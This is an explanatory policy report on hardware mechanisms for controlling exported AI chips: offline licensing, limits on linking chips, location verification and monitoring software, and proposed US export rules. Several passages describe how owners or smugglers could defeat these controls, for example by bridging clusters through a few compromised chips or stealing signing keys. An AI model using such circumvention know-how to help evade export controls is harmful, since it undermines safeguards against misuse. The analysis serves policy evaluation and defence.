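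| Interfere with the meter | Several meters check one another, and a mismatch cancels the remaining allowance |
| Save up licences for later | The regulator asks for signed proof of use before issuing more |

Petrie rates two security features as essential. The chip must verify its firmware and block older versions, and it must have memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for an attacker to change. Nvidia's documentation describes the first feature for the H100. Petrie infers that the H100 also has the second, because it has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere. Signed reports of a chip's firmware version, extra meters and physical protection against tampering would help, but Petrie ranks them lower.

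Secure memory could be in short supply. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of the kind that cannot be reset. If each licence permanently used up one bit, 100 bits would support six-day licences for about twenty months. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to run for eighteen days, which would also give a thief eighteen days of use. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a fresh request at every start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of past licences, but it makes the system more complicated.

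Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. One reason for optimism was that Nvidia had already built a restriction that was harder to build, when in 2021 it made some gaming cards recognise cryptocurrency mining and slow only that workload. But although Nvidia had described the limit on its RTX 3060 card as a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware, it accidentally released a driver within weeks of the launch that removed the limit in some configurations.

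Petrie's paper considers the case where the manufacturer accidentally signs and releases a faulty version of the licensing firmware. An owner can keep using that version indefinitely, because the chip will accept it as genuine. The regulator can still put pressure on owners to update by refusing new licences to any chip that has not installed the correction, but this works only if the fault does not let the chip run without a licence.

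### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A manufacturer that sells a fixed set in 2026 has to guess how people will train models in 2030. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed equipment whose rules could change after the sale. They were thinking more of international agreements on AI than of export licences. Two of them worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

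The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. First, even an attacker skilled in physical tampering must have no technically workable way to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device. Second, the people who set the rules must be able to change them without new hardware. To allow such changes, a separate processor that can run any program would do the checking on the device.

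*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes components to meet these requirements. A "guarantee processor" shares a secure enclosure with the AI chip and controls what the chip may do. One version repurposes the network interface controller, which passes data between the chip and the network. Chips form a cluster over encrypted connections, and the guarantee processors must approve which chips may join.

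A fixed set might allow 256 particular chips, and no others, to work together at full speed. A guarantee processor could enforce the same rule and later switch to a more complicated one. For instance, it could allow 2,000 chips to work together if the training run stays below a certain number of operations and the chips keep a signed log. The adjustable cap is between the two in flexibility, because the regulator can change the number but not the kind of rule.

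If developers found a way to train well over slow links, a regulator could update the flexible device's software, whereas a fixed set would need replacing. But the flexible device has a much harder security problem, because an attacker who gains control of its guarantee processor may be able to write the rules, while one who breaks a fixed set gains a bigger cluster. Buyers would also have to trust whoever legitimately held that power, including future governments, and could not know when buying their chips what the chips would still be able to do in three years.

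### Easier exports as a reward

None of these features makes a chip faster, so a chipmaker needs some other reason to include them. CNAS proposed market access as an incentive. BIS would state which security features it wanted, and chips that had them would be exempt from new export restrictions.

The argument begins with the problem that exporters and officials have no reliable way to tell who has a chip once it has left the country. BIS therefore restricts whole countries, which also blocks many harmless buyers. The main alternative, a list of forbidden companies, is easy to evade. A smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS adds that chips and training methods keep improving, so it takes less and less hardware to produce a model with a given dangerous ability. A rule based only on hardware therefore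 has to cover more and more products to have the same effect.

CNAS suggested starting with location verification, a rough check of where a chip is. For buyers in places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, BIS could presume approval for chips that have the feature and denial for chips that don't. It could later extend the scheme to bandwidth limits and offline licensing, which would make smuggled chips less valuable.

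In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), Burga turned this into draft regulatory text. It would have amended the January 2025 exception for small orders, which allowed each recipient about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. For riskier destinations, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, it would have cut the allowance to 3,200,000 TPP a year, or about 200 H100s, but kept the old limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate from BIS.

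Burga valued 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. A certificate would have let a seller ship each such customer up to 1,500 more chips a year, worth about $37.5 million at that price, without applying for a licence. That is a real incentive if a chipmaker has enough customers who want between 200 and 1,700 chips and would not wait for a licence.

The draft staggered its start dates because some features were nearly ready and others were not. Starting 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if the exporter and BIS could regularly verify that nobody had moved it to a forbidden destination. Starting ten months after publication, it could also qualify if it had a feature that made it much less useful for forbidden purposes, especially training dual-use models, for example by cutting its link speed or revoking its operating licence. In both cases the feature had to resist or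 reveal tampering and be costly to defeat. Burga suggested that the cost should rise with the number of chips, so that an attacker who had unlocked one could not unlock a thousand more at no extra cost.

The draft joined the two routes with "and/or", so a chipmaker could have earned the certificate with location verification alone. CNAS cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million to develop. Few companies would slow down their chips' links when a cheaper feature earned the same certificate. The proposal might well have produced hardly any fixed sets and a lot of chips that report their approximate location. The exemption in the March 2026 draft, by contrast, reportedly required both monitoring and a limit on linking.

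Burga answered several likely objections. BIS lacks the staff to test security features, so companies would have to prove that theirs worked, and the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help BIS judge. BIS could not write exact specifications for features that did not exist yet, so it would state goals and decide case by case. One approval would cover every identical chip, which would spare exporters the shipment-by-shipment reviews of the Notified Advanced Computing exception. Exporters would have to report evidence of tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke a certificate.

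Burga also cited a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted certain sensitive data from export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. The precedent suggests that an exemption can change what companies build, but encryption was a mature technology that customers already wanted, and customers are unlikely to want a limit on their own chips.

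Burga's best reply is about what happens if the security fails. The proposal only added restrictions for chips without the features, so a broken mechanism would have left buyers with the allowance they already had. The reply doesn't hold if a government instead uses the features to justify sales that it currently forbids, because a broken mechanism then leaves the government worse off than before.

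Supporters of these designs disagree about whether to take that risk. Petrie thought chipmakers might adopt offline licensing because it could let them sell to customers the rules exclude, and mentioned the controls on China. Burga ruled out China and Russia, arguing that a determined state could probably defeat any such mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues thought governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and saw more hope of avoiding new controls on countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies. Burga's position looks right given the evidence about tampering.

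Burga's amendment had nothing left to amend once the Commerce Department gave up the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Tampering, keys and development time

These mechanisms have to work against the chip's owner, who has physical access and as much time as necessary, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. Nvidia has said that the security features of the H100's generation are not meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks". CNAS accepts that existing features would need to be much stronger to resist a well-funded attacker.

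How much strengthening is needed depends on the buyer. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from owners who would spend little on tampering and fear discovery, through those who would spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who don't care whether anyone finds out. A German university is at one end and a Chinese military laboratory with smuggled chips is at the other. Petrie's firmware might be enough for the university. Petrie concedes that it is vulnerable to physical attack but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

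That reply works better for offline licensing than for fixed sets. To run 4,096 chips without licences, a smuggler has to defeat the mechanism on every chip, but linking sixteen groups of 256 may require defeating it on only one chip per group. The other chips in each group send their gradients at full speed to the compromised chip, which passes them to the compromised chips in other groups. O'Gara and colleagues describe using a few compromised devices as a bridge in this way. If each bridge has a single 50-gigabyte-per-second port, the training run would take under six days, as in the first row of the training table above, after the owner had tampered with sixteen chips. An owner might also link the groups without tampering with any chips, by sending data through the servers' main processors. That would be slower, and designers could deter it by adding delays to those connections.

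Stronger physical protection is possible in principle. A sealed enclosure could contain a fine electrical mesh that detects drilling, or a radio that detects changes in how its signals reflect inside. If the device detected an intrusion, it could erase the key it needs to start up, blow internal fuses or, in one proposal, ignite a thin layer of explosive-like particles on the surface of the chip. But engineers have developed much of this technology for smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure would have to let heat out. It would also make it harder for technicians to repair faults. And since a large cluster contains thousands of chips, even a very low rate of false alarms would interrupt training.

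The keys are another weak point, because a single theft can affect every chip. Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who obtained the manufacturer's could sign firmware without the restriction. Someone could also persuade an employee to sign a bad version of the firmware. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, demanded that the company remove its mining limits and leaked certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Criminals then used the certificates to disguise malware. These were not the keys for the chips' firmware, but the attack shows that people will target a chipmaker over a much less important restriction.

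Petrie proposes requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one. This would also make it harder for one government to switch off another country's chips, a possibility that underlies much of the later dispute over backdoors. It would not protect the manufacturer's key, and it would slow routine work because several organisations would have to keep issuing licences on time for hundreds of thousands of chips.

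Development time weakens the case for the more secure designs. Petrie put a hardware version of offline licensing two to four years away, and O'Gara and colleagues also expected significant changes to chip designs to take several years. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without the mechanisms, and those chips stay in use. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour features that owners can add to existing chips, but these are mostly firmware and software, which are the easiest to defeat. If Petrie's estimates carry over, the ten-month delay in Burga's draft would have been long enough to develop a firmware limit on link speed, but not to redesign a chip.

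By 2026 researchers had made many more proposals but had not produced a working fixed set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the H100's NVLink could already provide the fast connections inside a group, but that the enforced limit on connections outside it did not yet exist. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* called a full shutdown too crude because it would also stop unrelated work on the same system. It proposed building continuous control into the chip's architecture so that the chip would slow down only when necessary. A company seeking the exemption in the March 2026 draft could not have bought a chip with an enforced limit on linking, which may be why the draft reportedly called for software.

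## 2025 to early 2026: how chip sellers came to be asked to monitor chips after sale

Chipmakers could offer monitoring more easily than a limit on linking chips, because they could use existing methods or add new ones in a software update. In 2025 members of Congress, and then the White House, began asking for monitoring because of evidence that smugglers were taking AI chips to China.

### Evidence of smuggling

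The firmest smuggling figures come from criminal cases. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had charged China-linked smuggling rings with trying to export more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. That is about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, the price Burga used.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is about right, the prosecuted cases involve less than a twentieth as many chips as were smuggled in 2024 alone.

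*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a larger figure. Some analysts think more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. This figure is poor evidence of smuggling, because it refers to chips that Nvidia had "intentionally downgraded", presumably models such as the A800 and H20, which for long periods nobody needed to smuggle.

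### Ways to monitor a chip

A seller or government can monitor chips in several ways, listed here from the least to the most technical.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks before sale | Who the buyer appears to be and what it plans to do | Well-disguised front companies and anything that happens after delivery | The seller |
| Reports and audits | How many chips the buyer can account for | False reports and movements between audits | The buyer, the auditor and usually the seller |
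| Government visits | Whether the chips are on site that day | Later movements and most remote users | BIS |
| Usage data | How busy and healthy the chips are | Who is using them, and for what | The buyer and the chipmaker |
| Attestation | Whether a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Where it is and who is using it | Whoever checks the signed report, usually the chipmaker |
| Location verification | The greatest possible distance from a known server | The exact site, the owner and remote users | Whoever runs the servers |

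Before a sale, a company can look up who owns the buyer, ask where the chips will go and check that the site has enough electricity to run them. A smuggler with a convincing shell company may still pass these checks. CSIS notes that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Sellers can check more thoroughly by visiting buyers. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, July 2026) described a report that Nvidia had sent out field inspectors and called customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine.

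After the sale, the buyer can send regular inventories or let an auditor in. A July 2025 draft in the US House of Representatives counted periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. It also accepted certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for, if the companies kept secure control of them. Certification would suit Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad, but it would do little about a buyer willing to lie.

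Government inspectors are harder to fool, but smugglers sometimes manage it. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors saw the chips there, the smuggler shipped them to China.

BIS also has very few people to send. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, responsible for all kinds of controlled goods. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. A team that small can't visit every buyer of a few hundred chips, let alone return often enough to notice that the chips have gone. This is a strong practical reason to ask the seller to do the monitoring.

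Chips can also send back data about themselves. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for data-centre operators, uses a small program called an agent, which the operator installs on each server. The agent collects data such as power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view it. According to Nvidia, the agent cannot change the server's settings, and anyone can read its source code to check what it collects.

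The agent also collects data on NVLink and network connections. Heavy traffic among many busy chips would suggest they were working on one computation, so a seller might be able to spot a cluster. It would be harder to tell what the cluster was for, since a large scientific simulation can produce similar traffic.

For attestation, the agent has each GPU measure the firmware and settings it is running and sign the measurements with a key that Nvidia can recognise. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A customer who had altered the firmware would have to defeat the chip's security to pass.

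Nvidia does not describe any such signature for the usage data, which passes through a server that the customer controls, so a chip smuggler might be able to edit the agent's reports. Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100 and H200.

### Calculating a chip's location

A location check uses a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The signature prevents another computer closer to the server from answering in the chip's place.

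A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, which at 200 km per millisecond is 1,000 km. If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer in that time, the chip is within about 1,000 km of it. China's Hainan island is nearly twice that far away, and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so the chip is not in either place.

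The chip is usually much closer than the maximum, because cables do not run straight, and network equipment and signing take time. If these delays used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. But an inspector can't safely subtract them, since a smuggler might have a faster connection than assumed. The smuggler might also use radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for radio raises the limit to 1,500 km, which is still too short to reach the Chinese mainland from Singapore.

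CSIS reports that critics say smugglers could fool location checks with proxies, virtual private networks (which route traffic through another computer) or artificial delays. This is a real problem for a system that uses the delay to estimate a chip's distance, but a much weaker objection to one that uses it only to set a maximum distance. Extra delay makes a chip appear farther away, while a smuggler with chips in Shenzhen needs them to appear closer to Singapore. To do that, the smuggler would have to extract each chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server, which requires the kind of physical attack discussed earlier.

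Not responding at all would be easier. Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and large operators leave some of their chips switched off, so a chip that doesn't respond may be legal. If 1 per cent of 100,000 monitored chips failed to respond in a given week, somebody would have to ask about 1,000 chips, most of which would probably have a legitimate explanation.

Location checks are also less reliable near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip was in China only if the chip's reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, that early demonstrations were accurate to a few hundred miles. The experts they consulted saw location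 checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. That seems the right use, given how few inspectors there are.

The servers would be cheap. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 servers worldwide would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server, about the price of one H100. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal advice and staff to follow up suspicious results.

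Even a perfect location check would not identify a chip's user. CSIS points out that the user of a chip in Singapore might be an American university or a Chinese military contractor that rents it over the internet.

### The Chip Security Act and the AI Action Plan

On 8 May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would make location checks compulsory. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a House version a week later, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

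The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip, and every computer containing one, before export. The requirement applied to all foreign destinations, including Germany as well as Malaysia. Commerce could accept software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, as long as the technique was feasible when the bill became law.

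Anyone authorised to export the chips, including under a licence exception, would also have had to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. Attempts to fake a chip's location counted as tampering. The duty did not itself require exporters to look for problems, so much of the information would have had to come from the location checks.

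Commerce could have checked who owned exported chips and where they were, and kept a record of each chip's location and current user. Exporters would have had to provide the information. The record might have exposed a buyer who was collecting chips through many small purchases from different sellers, a pattern no single seller could see. It would also have given the US government a detailed list of other countries' computing equipment.

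In the bill's second stage, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had to assess within a year whether chips needed more security features. They were to consider ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, they were to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new security holes and the cost to an attacker of defeating it on a large scale. Commerce would then have had two years to require any features it considered appropriate. The bill did not mention limits on linking chips, although such a limit might have qualified.

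CSIS wrote that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The Senate text as introduced contains neither protection. CSIS may have been describing a later version, but the difference matters because much of the opposition was about remote shut-off.

The bill also offered the prospect of easier exports in return. Its opening section suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries, and Commerce was to recommend in its later annual reports ways to loosen the controls for chips with the new features. CNAS had proposed a similar exchange. But the bill required exporters to add the feature first, with no guarantee of easier exports later, whereas the March 2026 draft reportedly offered an exemption to those who accepted its conditions.

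Critics told CSIS's researchers that 180 days was far too short because major chip design changes take two to three years. This objection applies mainly to new hardware, and the bill allowed companies to comply using software. By late August 2025, an amendment in the US House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year instead of 180 days.

The White House took up the idea in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended that Commerce and White House officials work with industry to "explore" using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. It also called for more monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS had no officer. These recommendations did not bind exporters. The March 2026 draft's title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", suggests that Commerce intended to turn parts of the plan into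 rules.

### China's questions about the H20

These proposals soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed its April restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reported that the regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

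Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both the Chinese accusation and the American proposals in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that Nvidia's chips did not have remote shut-off functions and should not have them.

Reber's main argument was that a built-in control is a security risk because it gives attackers a single target. Anyone who captured it could disable chips in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. Good security uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not bring down the whole system.

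Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access made people distrust the chip. CSIS adds that European and Asian companies used the affair to market their own products as more private.

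Reber also rejected a comparison with phones, which owners can locate or erase remotely, because owners choose to use those features and control them. Reber compared a permanent shut-off function to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

These are good arguments against shut-off functions. The theft of Nvidia's signing certificates in 2022 shows that attackers can steal a chipmaker's secrets, and the damage would be far greater if those secrets could stop other people's chips. The arguments are less convincing against location checks. An attacker who took over the location servers could learn roughly where some chips were, but could not use a simple signed reply to switch them off or read their data. A location check also does not need access to any content, unlike the Clipper chip, which gave the government access to the content of messages.

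CNAS had already argued for narrow verification before the dispute, saying that a simple signal can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its precise address or what it is doing. CNAS rejected the Clipper chip as a model and pointed instead to the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software while protecting the owner's data. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that software experts also thought companies could verify location without weakening a chip's security.

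The privacy argument depends on the check collecting little information. If many servers contact a chip every few minutes, their operator can learn more about where it is and when it is running. A connection to an outside server also gives hackers something to attack. The operator could collect less by checking rarely, recording only whether the chip passed, and deleting the timing data. A company in Jakarta might still prefer an independent body to run the servers, rather than Nvidia or the US government.

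China's suspicion also had some basis, even though Nvidia had designed the H20 well before the Senate bill appeared. The bill's second stage called for officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. O'Gara and colleagues had suggested that reliable location reports could be combined with "deactivating" chips in countries under export controls. Whatever a chip could do on arrival, a Chinese buyer had reason to worry that a future update would add a penalty, such as deactivation, for failing a location check.

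CSIS considered the loss of trust a bigger drawback than the engineering. It noted that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had recently reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. CSIS preferred voluntary verification, with easier access to American chips for companies that took part. But sales lost to distrust are hard to measure, and the H20 case is weak evidence about other countries because China already wanted to replace American chips with its own.

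### Nvidia's monitoring software

By December 2025, Nvidia had built its own location check and demonstrated it privately but had not yet released it, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Customers would be able to install it as an optional software update. It used the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while it is being processed, and estimated location from signal delays. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that the check could indicate which country a chip was in, but appeared to work only on Blackwell chips.

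Nvidia had produced a working version of location checks about seven months after Cotton introduced the bill. This undercuts the claim that such checks needed years of chip redesign, at least for recent chip models.

Nvidia presented its new monitoring service mainly as a way for operators to find overheating, faults and wasted capacity. In December it called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. This was consistent with Reber's position in August, since customers chose to install the software and could remove it. For the same reason, the service was of little use against smugglers, who would not install it.

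The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia described the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of its products for export compliance. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays and data from the servers. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

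These companies can now avoid the software only by buying from someone else, while other customers can still decline it. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of those in use, since the company sells millions a year. Earlier that month, Representative Bill Foster had said that Nvidia had privately told him it could locate its chips, as Vlachakis reported in *NVIDIA* (2026) for the Greek site Techblog. Being able to locate chips that run the right software does not mean being able to locate every chip.

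Some buyers may accept monitoring if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the American server company, which has a hub in Malaysia, would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. This is one seller's opinion, but it supports the idea behind a conditional exemption. Rudometkin also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

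### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for H200 sales to China. It used the less technical methods, requiring exporters to obtain information about their customers and have the chips tested before shipment. It did not require location verification.

The Chinese recipient had to have procedures for screening its customers, so that military users and other prohibited parties could not rent the chips remotely. The exporter had to describe these procedures and the site's physical security to BIS. It also had to list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company was based in one of them. If the recipient rented out computing power, the exporter had to verify that the recipient would not pass model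 weights (a model's trained parameters) to users the exporter had not disclosed, unless BIS authorised it.

These conditions cover who uses a chip, which location checks miss. But the recipient supplies nearly all the information. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate, although its officers can visit sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Tang and Tran thought the conditions would be difficult to audit once the chips had arrived, because companies can redirect them and use shell companies to hide who benefits.

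The testing requirement was stricter. An independent, US-headquartered laboratory had to confirm each shipment's technical specifications, including computing power, memory and link speed. The lab could have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and no Chinese company could control it. It could test a sample instead of every chip. Testing would catch an exporter that shipped a more powerful chip than it had described, but it would not show whether a chip later reached a military user.

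The chips also entered the United States for the tests, which made them subject to a 25 per cent tariff that President Trump announced the next day. The new policy did not cover shipments directly from Taiwan to China. Covington (2026), a law firm, explained that foreign-made chips would therefore presumably have to enter the United States, incur the tariff and be tested before going on to China.

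BIS also limited the total computing power, measured in TPP, that an exporter could send to China and Macau to half of what it had shipped to American customers in the same model of chip. Some researchers thought this would allow just under a million H200s, according to Tang and Tran. That is about seven times the median estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Actual sales were likely to be much lower, because the Chinese government had reportedly told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research.

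Nvidia's location software did not yet appear to cover the H200, which may help explain why BIS did not require it. BIS could still have required regular inventories or usage reports after delivery, and it could add such conditions to individual licences. The rule itself required neither, so exporters had to do less monitoring of large sales to China than the March 2026 draft would reportedly have required for small sales to friendly countries.

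## March 2026: what the draft required and why it was withdrawn

Six weeks after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, it sent the White House a rule that would have covered AI chip sales to almost every other country. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) received the text, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 26 February 2026. OIRA, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), collects other agencies' comments on important rules before publication.

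BIS wrote the draft to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the government's list of planned rules, where BIS said it intended to issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the old rule, but had left it in the regulations. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce told the auditors on 30 January 2026 that it had started to rescind the rule but had not taken the steps needed to finish. OIRA had the draft four weeks later.

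BIS submitted the draft as a final rule, which it could have published as soon as the review ended, without first asking the public for comments. Even so, officials later described the text as preliminary.

A source told Axios that the draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth version BIS had produced. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to sign the draft before it could leave the department. OMB then had until 12 March to return the results of the review.

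The draft became public on 5 March, when Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported it and warned that the rule "could change substantially or be shelved entirely". Later that day, Reuters published details from a document it had seen, including the two conditions for small purchases.

### The wording of the two conditions

Almost everything known about the conditions comes from one sentence by Alper and Nellis. They wrote that, for a sale to be exempt, the exporter "would have to monitor" the chips, and the recipient would have to "agree to use software" that stopped anyone from linking them to other chips in a "cluster". The sentence paraphrases the draft, and the public has never seen the legal wording.

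Some later accounts changed the condition's meaning. A day after the Reuters report, TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules, 200K+ Units Need Investment* (2026) described software that would prevent "large-scale clusters". Alper and Nellis did not include "large-scale" in the condition, but they explained "cluster" as the industry's term for large groups of chips, which is probably where the phrase came from. The difference could matter to a buyer. A university might have been free to connect a few hundred chips if the draft restricted only large-scale clusters, but might not have been allowed to connect even two servers if it restricted all linking to other chips.

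Fudan University suggested that the United States might require "lifecycle-wide monitoring" of how buyers use their chips. It also expected exporters to check a customer's business record, source of funds and ultimate owner, and thought location verification might become a precondition. These are reasonable guesses based on existing BIS guidance and the Chip Security Act, but Reuters reported only that the exporter would monitor the chips, which could mean much less than monitoring the buyer.

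The draft required the recipient to agree to use the software, so an exporter could perhaps have shipped the chips once it had a signed promise, before the software was installed. The meaning of "monitor" would have determined whether the exporter then had to confirm that the software was running.

### The tiers

The exemption was the lowest level of a system that set stricter requirements for larger purchases. Reuters and Bloomberg described the same general structure but differed on some details. The table gives Bloomberg's version as TrendForce, Fudan University and the technology site Tom's Hardware summarised it.

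| Size of purchase | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Could need a licence, with an exemption if the exporter and recipient met the two conditions | Simplified review for up to 1,000 GB300s, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances | Preclearance from Commerce before applying for a licence |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Preclearance, with no separate step at 100,000 in the summaries |
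| Above that | Foreign investment in US AI data centres or security guarantees | Host government's participation, strict security commitments and "matching" US investment |

For the largest projects, Reuters reported that the US government was considering requiring either investment or security guarantees, while Bloomberg reported that a country would have to offer both. The difference would have decided whether such a project could go ahead in a country whose government was unwilling to fund American data centres. Even in Bloomberg's version, the draft did not say how much investment would count as matching.

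Reuters also described the limits in terms of chips in general, whereas Bloomberg specified Nvidia's GB300s. Fudan interpreted the lowest limit as 1,000 GB300s or other chips with the same total computing power, which would have allowed a buyer several thousand older chips.

It is also unclear whether the limits applied per shipment, per installation or per company. For the smallest tier, Reuters referred to "installations", while TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg referred to shipments. For the largest, TrendForce described more than 200,000 GB300s owned by a single company in one country. A limit per shipment would have let a company buy 900 chips every few months and stay in the smallest tier. To do the same under a limit per installation, it would have had to split the chips among several buildings, and under a limit per company, among several subsidiaries.

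Buyers would have had good reason to look for such gaps. Reuters reported that firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have to provide government-to-government assurances, which no firm can give by itself. If this tier began at 1,000 chips, as seems likely, a start-up in Lyon that wanted 1,500 would have had to persuade the French government to make commitments to the US government. For 900 chips, it would have needed only a seller willing to monitor them and a promise to use the anti-clustering software. If that software worked, it would have made splitting an order less useful, because the buyer could not have combined the chips from separate orders into one cluster.

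The way chips were counted could make a large difference, as the case of the British company Nscale shows. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 GPUs at four sites in the United States and Europe. Chips installed in the United States are not exports, and if the limit applied to one company in one country, the European sites might each have fallen well below it. If the limit applied to the whole project, Nscale would have been at or near the top tier. Either way, as Fudan pointed out, the European sites would have needed American approval.

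Some of these discrepancies might exist because the outlets saw different versions of the draft. BIS had written six, and it isn't known whether Reuters or Bloomberg saw the same one as Axios's source. It is equally possible that reporters summarized the same complicated provisions in different ways.

### The computing power of 1,000 GB300s

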